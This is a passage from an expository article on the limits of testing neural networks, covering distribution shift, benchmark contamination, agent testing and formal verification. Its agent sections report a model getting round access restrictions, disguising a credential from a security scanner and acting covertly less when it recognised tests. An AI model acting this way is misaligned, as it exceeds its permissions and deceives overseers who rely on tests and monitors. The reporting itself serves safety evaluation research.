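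On this account, we learn as little about rare skills from an accurate loss forecast as we do about rare failures from an accurate error rate. If a skill matters for one token in a million and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss falls by only 0.000005.

In other recent theories, the exponent results from how networks pack many features into a limited number of units, or may also depend on the architecture and training method. Simon and colleagues see a 2026 paper by Cagnetta and colleagues as progress towards predicting exponents in advance.

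None of these theories gives a model size at which today's scaling laws will fail. In the geometric account, the power law lasts until data become the limiting factor or the loss approaches E, whose value is uncertain. In the skill-based account, it lasts as long as rarer skills keep following the same frequency pattern, and experiments on existing models have not yet tested whether they do.

Kaplan and colleagues derived a limit from their own curves. They compared the loss predicted from compute with the lowest loss that the corresponding amount of data should allow. Because their recommended models used so little data, the curves eventually crossed, and beyond that point the predicted loss was lower than the data law permitted. They put the crossing at around a trillion weights, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their predictions to break down before it. At least one of the laws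 therefore had to fail, but the crossing did not establish which one or how soon.

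## What happens when inputs in use differ from the tests?

Scaling laws forecast the loss of larger models from measurements of smaller ones, but that loss is still an average over text that resembles the test text. In use, a network may receive kinds of input that its developers never sampled, such as digits from another country or tissue slides from another hospital. Researchers call a difference between the distribution of test inputs and the distribution of inputs in use a distribution shift.

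Without further assumptions, test results put no limit on how many errors a network will make when its inputs change. The digit reader in the earlier example misread 50 of 10,000 images. A second network could agree with it on every image that can occur in domestic mail but read every foreign 1 as a 7. No test on domestic mail, however large, could distinguish the two. Litman and Guo used a similar construction to show that a training record cannot determine a network's outputs on unseen inputs.

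### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved a more general result in 1996, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set when that error is averaged equally over all possible ways of labelling the inputs.

For example, suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labeled yes or no, and the training set contains five of them. The other three can be labeled in eight ways, all compatible with the training data. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those three inputs, one of the eight labelings matches all three predictions, three match two, three match one, and one matches none. On average across the eight labelings, the algorithm gets half of the unseen inputs right, which is no better than guessing.

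The theorem does not show that learning fails on real data, because almost all the labellings in its average have no pattern. Randomly labelling the 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels amounts to a separate coin toss for each image. Moving a pen stroke by one pixel would then change the label half the time, whereas in real handwriting it rarely changes which character was written. The theorem's average case therefore resembles Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels, not the one with true labels.

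Learning therefore depends on how well the algorithm's inductive bias matches the structure of the data. We can't infer from the theorem how good that match is for any real task, but a held-out test can measure it. If the labels were coin tosses, the test would correctly show an error rate of about 50 percent. But if the distribution changes, the tester needs another assumption, about how the old and new distributions are related, to apply the test result to the new one.

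### Assumptions that link two distributions

Some shifts change only the mix of input types that the test covered. Suppose adults wrote 9,000 of the test digits, with 27 errors, and children wrote 1,000, with 23 errors. The error rates are 0.3 and 2.3 percent. For a school where children write 90 percent of the mail, the postal service can predict an error rate of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 2.3, or about 2.1 percent, without labelling any new images. The prediction assumes that the children at the school write like those in the test.

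Even without separate error rates for each group, if no input becomes more than w times as likely as before, the overall error rate can grow by at most a factor of w. In the school example, w is 9, so the error rate is at most 4.5 percent. But if the new distribution includes a kind of input that never occurred in the old one, w is infinite and there is no such limit. In Kaur's hypothetical case, where the model fails only on prompts that are very rare in the test and common in use, w is huge.

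Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that can cover inputs with no counterpart in the test. It applies to yes-or-no classifiers from some class H. For a classifier h, an old distribution S and a new distribution T,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on old and new inputs. The distance term, ½d, is the largest difference, for any pair of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The last term, λ, is the combined error ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) of the best shared model h*, the classifier in H that minimizes this sum.

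To prove the bound, start with new inputs, where h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs exceeds the rate on old inputs by at most ½d. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if h has an error rate of 0.5 percent on old inputs, ½d is 4 percent, and h* has error rates of 0.3 and 0.7 percent on the two sets of inputs, then the error rate of h on new inputs is at most 5.5 percent.

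A developer can measure the first term with labelled data from the old setting. If H has a finite VC dimension, the developer can estimate the distance using only unlabelled inputs from both settings. But λ includes an error rate on new inputs, so measuring it requires labels from the new setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an analysis of how to estimate λ when some of those labels are available. With such labels, though, a developer who only wants to evaluate a network can measure its new error rate directly.

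Assuming that λ is small can be a serious mistake. In some countries, people write a 1 with a long upstroke that looks like a 7 from other countries. Suppose 5 percent of the images in each of two countries have this shape, but it means 1 in one country and 7 in the other. Any classifier is then wrong about these images in at least one country, so λ is at least 5 percent. The two sets of images might look identical, and then the distance is zero and unlabelled data cannot reveal the problem.

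The distance term causes a different problem for neural networks. If H contains one network that perfectly separates old inputs from new ones and another that always answers no, then ½d equals 1 and the bound is vacuous. A new scanner that adds a faint tint to every image could have this effect, even if the tint doesn't affect the digit reader's output. Like uniform convergence, the bound has to cover classifiers that training would never produce. Estimating the distance also takes a lot of data. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, reducing the allowance for sampling error to 10 percentage points takes about 80 billion unlabelled inputs from each setting.

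### Rebuilding a test from scratch

Theory therefore allows anything from no loss of accuracy to complete failure, so researchers have had to measure what happens. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) kept the shift as small as they could by closely following the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 from the collection its creators had used, and 10,000 for ImageNet from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals.

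Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Chance could not explain this drop, because the sampling error was about one point at 95 percent confidence.

Another possible cause was that developers had spent almost a decade tuning models on the same test images. If so, newer models, which had benefited from more of this tuning, should have lost more accuracy on the new images, but they lost less. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a 10-point improvement on the old test became about 11 points on the new one. The ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had cost all models about the same amount of accuracy, but the newer models' gains over older ones were real.

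Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how people had selected the images affected the models' scores. Online workers had judged whether each photo showed the object in its label. On only the photos that most workers accepted, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On photos chosen to match the original test's acceptance rates, they scored 11.8 points lower. All these photos came from the same pool and had correct labels.

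In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching was flawed because only about ten workers had judged each photo, which made the acceptance rates noisy. If seven out of ten workers accept a photo from a pool of mostly poor candidates, its true acceptance rate is probably below 70%. If the photo comes from ImageNet, whose creators had already removed poor photos, its true rate is more likely to be above 70%. Matching photos by their measured rates therefore fills the new test with harder photos.

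When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photo, the average acceptance rate was 85.2 percent for the original test and 80.7 percent for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained, so most of the drop came from an unintended change in difficulty. This makes the networks look better, but it also shows how hard it is to draw a second sample from the same distribution when nobody has defined that distribution precisely. A developer who claims that a test represents real use has the same problem and less control over the data.

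### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern in Recht's results suggested that accuracy might be predictable after a shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for it in more than 3,000 models, from decades-old statistical methods to modern networks. They converted accuracies to the probit scale, which expresses each percentage as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On this scale, 50 percent is 0, 84.1 percent is 1 and 97.7 percent is 2. The old and new accuracies then fell close to a straight line,

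Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit conversion and u and v depend on the pair of datasets. The line explained 99.6 percent of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4 percent on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not away from it.

Recht and colleagues had already suggested a simple model that produces such a line. It assigns each image a difficulty and each network a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve on both tests, the networks' accuracies fall exactly on a line. If the new images are harder by an amount that lowers every network by 0.4 on the probit scale, a network with 84.1 percent accuracy falls to 72.6 percent, but one with 97.7 percent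 falls only to 94.5 percent. This would explain why better networks lost less accuracy on the rebuilt tests.

Developers can use the line to extrapolate from existing models to a new one. They fit u and v by testing the existing models on labelled data from the new setting, then use the line to predict how the new model will perform there. Because they need those labels to fit the line, they cannot use it to predict accuracy in a setting that nobody has sampled.

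Not every shift produces a linear relationship between accuracy on the old and new data. One of Miller's exceptions was Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer in tissue slides, where the new slides came from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models that were 95 percent accurate on slides from the old hospitals ranged from about 50 percent (chance level) to 95 percent accurate on slides from the new one.

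Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the relationship can reverse. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the hospitals used in training and lowered it on the new one. They found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets. In such cases, a developer who follows the standard advice to keep the model with the best held-out score discards the models that would work best elsewhere.

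A network that does better on familiar data can do worse on new data when the training data contain a misleading clue. If cows usually stand on grass in the old photos and on sand in the new ones, a network that relies more on the background does better on the old photos and worse on the new ones. Teney and colleagues also showed how earlier studies could have missed this inverse pattern. It disappeared when they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together.

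Later studies of larger models also cast doubt on the idea of a single scale of difficulty. *OODBench* (2026) tests models that process both images and text. The models' accuracy losses on different sets of hard images had correlations above 0.9. But the correlation between their losses on hard images and on images from outside the usual distribution was −0.65, so the unusual images were not simply harder versions of the familiar ones.

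Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether success on one test whose inputs differ from the training data predicts success on another. They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 128 examples from one dataset, and tested them on seven others. The results for the largest model in each of two families show how much accuracy depends on the choice of test. The first row gives accuracy on new examples from the training dataset, and chance level is 50 percent in every row.

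| Test set | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (used in training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A developer would choose OPT after checking only SciTail, but OLMo2 after checking only PAWS. Boglioni and colleagues also followed each model through training and controlled for its accuracy on the original dataset. The remaining correlation between two shifted tests could be positive for one model and negative for another, with no clear trend by model size. The study covers one task and models well behind the 2026 frontier, but its results don't support treating "robustness" as a single property that one extra test can measure.

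Some algorithms try to predict accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled inputs alone, for example from how confident a network is or how often several networks agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares them. They fail under one of the shifts that developers most need to detect, where the new setting changes the share of groups that differ in a strong misleading clue, like the cows on sand. On groups without such a clue, the predicted and actual rankings had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

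### Equal test scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Which model a developer gets may depend on the random numbers that set the starting weights, whereas a misleading clue in the data should affect every network trained on that data in a similar way.

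A simple model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. In it, β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, 30 percent of the population is infected at once in the first version and 4.5 percent in the second.

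D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in their random starting point. On ImageNet, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. ImageNet scores did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images. The standard deviation was much smaller on some other stress tests, such as 0.3 points on brightened images.

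The same happened with a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies performed similarly on images from the four types of camera used in training. On a fifth type, their accuracy varied more, and two copies differed markedly in how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease.

Stress test results therefore apply to the particular network tested, not to others trained the same way. If a hospital tests a network on its own cameras and the manufacturer later retrains it with the same data and settings, the new network may have the same held-out score but fail on those cameras. This strengthens the case for Littlewood's advice to treat a changed program as a new one.

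### Far from the training data

Theorists have worked out what some simple networks do outside the range of their training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Along any straight path away from the origin, each first-layer unit eventually stays either on, with an output that changes at a constant rate, or off, with an output of zero. Once every unit has settled, the output of a two-layer network also changes at a constant rate.

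Any ReLU network becomes linear at some distance, but that distance could be enormous. Xu and colleagues proved that the slope at distance t differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks as 1/t. Their proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss in the infinite-width regime where the neural tangent kernel stays fixed. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range.

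A network's errors can be large outside the tested range when the function it learns is curved. Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1 and continues beyond 1 in a straight line with slope 2, the slope of x² at 1. At x = 3 it predicts 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100. Testing it on new examples between −1 and 1 would not reveal these errors.

If the true function is linear, the network can extrapolate correctly, but only if the training data cover every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions, the network approaches the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows. In experiments, networks did much worse when one input always had the same value or some inputs were never positive. Xu and colleagues relate these gaps in the data to misleading clues. For example, if camels appear only in deserts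 in a collection of images, some combinations of animal and background are missing.

Networks can also extrapolate on harder tasks if an engineer builds the nonlinear step into the design. For example, the shortest distance to a town is the smallest sum obtained by adding each neighbouring town's shortest distance to the length of the connecting road. If the network takes the minimum by design, its adjustable parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. Graph networks with this design predicted well on larger road networks than those in training. The guarantee rests on knowledge of the task, like the proof of monotonicity in Bishop and colleagues' method. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to recognise a harmful request. The theorem also does not cover Transformers, which rescale their internal values between layers.

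### Tests that resemble the training data too closely

A language model's test score can also mislead if the test questions appeared in its training text, a problem called benchmark contamination. The score then reflects memory as well as skill, whereas users ask questions that were not in the training text. Contamination is hard to rule out. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the training text of OPT and OLMo2 included the test sets, because most of their checks were inconclusive.

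In 2025, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that models have to repair. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, they gave models only the description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. Models named the right file in up to 76 percent of cases, compared with at most 53 percent for projects outside the benchmark. We would expect this gap if the models had memorised the benchmark's projects, though other causes, such as clearer descriptions, may explain some of it.

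Researchers can reduce the problem by changing the test questions. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell for all the models tested when only the numbers changed, and adding one irrelevant clause lowered it by up to 65 percent. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures don't indicate current accuracy. The method is still useful because an altered test can show that a score depends on details that should not matter. Stanovsky and colleagues' rephrased requests showed this for safety.

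### Agents that create their own inputs

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. Unlike a digit reader, which has no influence on the mail it receives, an agent partly determines its own inputs, because each action changes what it sees next. A more capable or persistent agent can therefore reach situations that its predecessors never did, even if users give it the same tasks.

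Task length matters too. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action at one step in 1,000, independently of earlier steps. At least one such action would occur in about 2 percent of 20-step tests and about 99 percent of 5,000-step tasks. Short tests can predict results on long tasks this way only if the rate stays constant, and there is evidence that it may not.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

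One of the incidents occurred during an internal benchmark in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour looking for a way around the restrictions on external access, found one and submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, but that was no evidence that the restrictions would stop a more persistent model.

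In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised a credential so a security scanner would not detect it. OpenAI points out that each step in a sequence of actions can look acceptable even if the outcome would not be. The company built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the work.

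OpenAI then recreated a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The account gives no failure rates, and no outsider has confirmed it. Replaying known incidents also cannot show how well the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. But the company had little reason to exaggerate the shortcomings of its own tests, so the report is good evidence that such gaps occur in practice.

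### When the model can recognise the test

A change of scanner affects the digit reader whether or not the network can detect it. A language model, however, may be able to recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result. In Ben-David's terms, such a model contains a classifier that separates test inputs from real ones, and the model's behaviour can depend on the classifier's output. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could score perfectly on any number of tests it recognised.

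In 2025, Needham and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to measure how well models can tell the two apart. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for their human baseline.

In a joint study in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or underperforming on purpose. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. However, they also found causal evidence that the model acted covertly less often when it believed it was being tested than when it did not, so they could not rule out that recognising the tests accounted for some of the improvement. In an experimental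 training run, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

Newer models have shown the same tendency. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published later that month, reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo had seen high levels of stated awareness of being tested in preliminary testing and did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. These results come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend.

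Evaluation awareness does not show that a model is hiding anything. Many test scenarios are artificial, and a capable model should detect this, just as an employee may recognise a fire drill and still leave by the correct exit. Some of the evidence for evaluation awareness depends on what models write in their reasoning, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

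Awareness weakens a test more when the model recognises a larger share of the test runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.4 percent of runs and recognises 20 percent of them as tests. Even if all the misbehaviour occurred in the other 80 percent, the rate there would be only 0.5 percent, so the overall result is still a good guide to real use if the unrecognised runs otherwise resemble it. But if the model recognises 99 percent of the runs, the same overall rate could mean that it misbehaves in up to 40 percent of those it does not recognise. Because models may recognise tests without saying so, evaluators seldom know which case applies.

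Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying recorded tasks, but a more capable model may detect smaller differences between tests and real use. Limited, monitored use of the kind OpenAI describes avoids this problem because the tasks are real. But it samples only what current users ask for under current safeguards, and the model's failures can do real harm.

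## Can a trained network be proved correct on every input?

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do, on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. The proof would therefore hold even for a model that recognises tests. To verify a trained network, an analyst fixes the weights, defines the input set and writes the specification as a condition on the outputs. A program called a verifier then calculates a range certain to contain every output the network can produce from that set. If the whole range satisfies the specification, so does the network, however the inputs in the set are distributed.

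The calculation is easy to follow for a network with one input and two hidden units,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest method tracks the range of each unit separately. The first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This is correct but too wide. To reach −1, the first unit would have to be 0, which happens only at x = 0, while the second is 1, which happens only at x = 2.

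Splitting the input range at x = 1 gives the true output range, 0 to 1. Below 1, the second unit is off and y = x, which ranges from 0 to 1. Above 1, both units are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This works only if the verifier keeps the expressions in x. If it tracked only ranges, the units in the upper half would range from 1 to 2 and from 0 to 1, and y could still appear to reach 2.

Modern verifiers mostly use bound propagation, which encloses each bent ReLU between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) lies between x − 1 and x/2 for all x from 0 to 2. Subtracting the ReLU from x shows that y lies between x/2 and 1, which gives the exact range without a split. The flat line at 0 also lies below ReLU(x − 1), but it gives a looser bound, showing only that y is at most x, which can be 2.

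### Why some proofs take too long

In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true function build up from layer to layer. When the final range is too wide, the verifier splits the problem, usually into one case where a particular unit is on and another where it is off. It bounds each case again, discards those it has proved and splits the rest, a procedure called branch and bound. If n units can each be on or off, there may be 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

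Verifiers can usually discard most of these cases in large groups, but nobody knows a method that always avoids exponential growth. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Thousands of other problems, many from scheduling and logic, are also NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast general method for any of them, and a fast method for one could be used to solve all the others quickly.

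The proof turns logical formulas into networks. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition "a or b or not c" fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such unit per condition can count how many fail, and extra units can reject inputs between 0 and 1. The count can be zero exactly when all the conditions can hold together, and deciding whether they can is a standard NP-complete problem.

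The theorem concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of an annual contest between verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One benchmark consists of 100 networks made from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

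### Collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units, takes five inputs, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Under one specification, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers could write such rules because the inputs are few and each has a physical meaning.

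The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and rule within the limit of about two minutes per combination. They proved that the rule held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

Bishop and colleagues' method of combining proof with a few tests requires a monotonic function, and the ACAS Xu networks may not be monotonic. Another benchmark appears, from its name, to test whether they are. Four tools found counterexamples in all 50 of its cases, although its designers may have chosen cases they expected to fail.

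### Adversarial examples

Nobody can write a comparable rule for handwriting, so researchers usually verify a weaker property called local robustness. They take one correctly classified image and check whether any small change to its pixels can alter the network's answer.

They chose this property because of adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013. In a 2014 example, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photo of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference. A network had identified the panda with 57.7 percent confidence, but it classified the altered photo as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

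Goodfellow and colleagues explained this as the sum of many small effects. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel can rise or fall by 0.05. Random changes mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.14. If an attacker chooses the sign of each change to match the sign of that pixel's weight, the score moves by 3.92, or 28 times as much. Testing random changes to an image is therefore a poor way to find the worst change.

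Searching deliberately for input changes that cause errors is better, but it can also miss some. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences against adversarial examples and broke six completely and one partly, using attacks that the original researchers had not tried. A proof of local robustness rules out all attacks within the stated limit, including those not yet invented.

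### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The 2026 competition's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases, up from 16 benchmarks in the previous competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The best tools in 2026 combined bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182, so it settled 94 percent of the cases.

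The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, ImageNet photos | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Robustness to small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
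| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Robustness to small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Robustness to small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision Transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness to changes of 1/255 per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. The Vision Transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 cases unsettled. Transformers multiply varying quantities together, and straight-line bounds fit these products less tightly than they fit a ReLU. The benchmark was also harder because its designers had removed the cases that a simple method could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases, but this result is doubtful. The designers had also removed cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark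 can hardly expose false proofs, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten results on other benchmarks.

The overall figure of 94 percent is not an estimate for networks in general, because researchers choose the cases, often so that tools can finish in time. Nearly a third of the cases come from one benchmark with tiny text classifiers, and the winner settled all of those cases. Without that benchmark, the winner's share is 91 percent.

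Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one such error, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although two researchers had built it in two months, mostly by having the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 write the code. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

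Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at every step, and two computers may round differently. An input very close to the limit can therefore satisfy the specification on one machine and violate it on another.

### From one image to the next

A robustness proof extends one test result to every image within a small distance of the tested one. It does not cover a new photo of the same object, which usually differs far more. For new photos, developers still rely on sampling. They measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

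Training a network to be easier to certify lowers its ordinary accuracy. One of the six networks that Ladner and colleagues list was trained on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. It has an ordinary accuracy of 83.5 percent and a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent, while the CIFAR-10 network that Bazinet and colleagues certified has an ordinary accuracy of about 94 percent. For changes of up to 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the list is 35.5 percent, with an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 percent.

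If nobody used the 10,000 test images to choose the first network, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95 percent confidence that the network classifies at least 64.8 percent of new images from the same distribution correctly and robustly. This combines a proof about images near each test image with a statistical inference about new ones. Computing time also limits how many images can be certified. A wider version of the network had a certified accuracy of only 60.3 percent, but the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on another 14.3 percent of the images.

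### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtained certificates without analysing the weights by building a new classifier around the network. This classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer.

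Let p be the probability that the network gives this answer to a noisy copy. Moving the input by a distance d (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Because the old and new clouds overlap, the probability can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), whatever the network does. Φ⁻¹ is the probit conversion used earlier for accuracy on the line, and Φ reverses it. The answer stays the most common one while this value is above one half, which holds for every d smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 1.16. If p_A is the probability of the top answer and p_B that of the runner-up, the more general formula is

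R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Each certificate therefore holds with 99.9 percent confidence instead of certainty. The samples are known to be independent because the evaluator generates the noise, but their number limits the radius. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the evaluator can claim only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Doubling that radius with the same σ would take about 5 × 10^14 copies.

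The method works for networks of any size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent accuracy within a radius of 0.5, for a smoothed classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent. Carlini and colleagues (2022) used an image generator to remove the noise before classification, which raised certified accuracy to 71 percent and ordinary accuracy to about 83 percent. But the radius is small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker who spread a change of 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 values in an image could alter each by only 0.0013, a third of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

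### Shorter proofs through understanding

Local robustness covers only inputs near known ones. To prove a claim about all inputs, a verifier needs to handle many of them at once. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network for a way to do this. Their *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* uses mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights and internal activity produce its answers.

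"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs for small one-layer Transformers trained to return the largest of K numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, inputs, and a computer can check them all. With ten numbers, there are more than 10^18, which is too many to check one by one.

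These models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention to the output. Someone who knows this can prove each step separately. For each possible largest number, the proof checks whether smaller numbers could take enough attention to change the answer. This requires on the order of 64^3 (about 262,000) cases, and the work grows far more slowly with K than the number of inputs does.

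Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model and generally certified lower accuracy, but certified accuracy fell less when the explanation used in the proof matched the model more closely. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A model's attention weights consist of a simple pattern plus many small irregularities, and a proof has to assume that all the irregularities contribute to a wrong answer. If there are 100 irregularities of size 0.1, the proof must allow for a total of 10, although the total would be about 1 if their signs were random.

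In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to small networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of clock arithmetic. Their proofs took about a third of the time needed to check every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the models. Explanations from earlier research gave no meaningful guarantee of accuracy, so attempting a proof can also reveal that an explanation is incomplete.

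No comparable proof exists for a large language model, whose mechanisms researchers only partly understand. Irregularities are also likely to become a bigger problem as networks grow, because larger networks have more of them.

### Heuristic arguments

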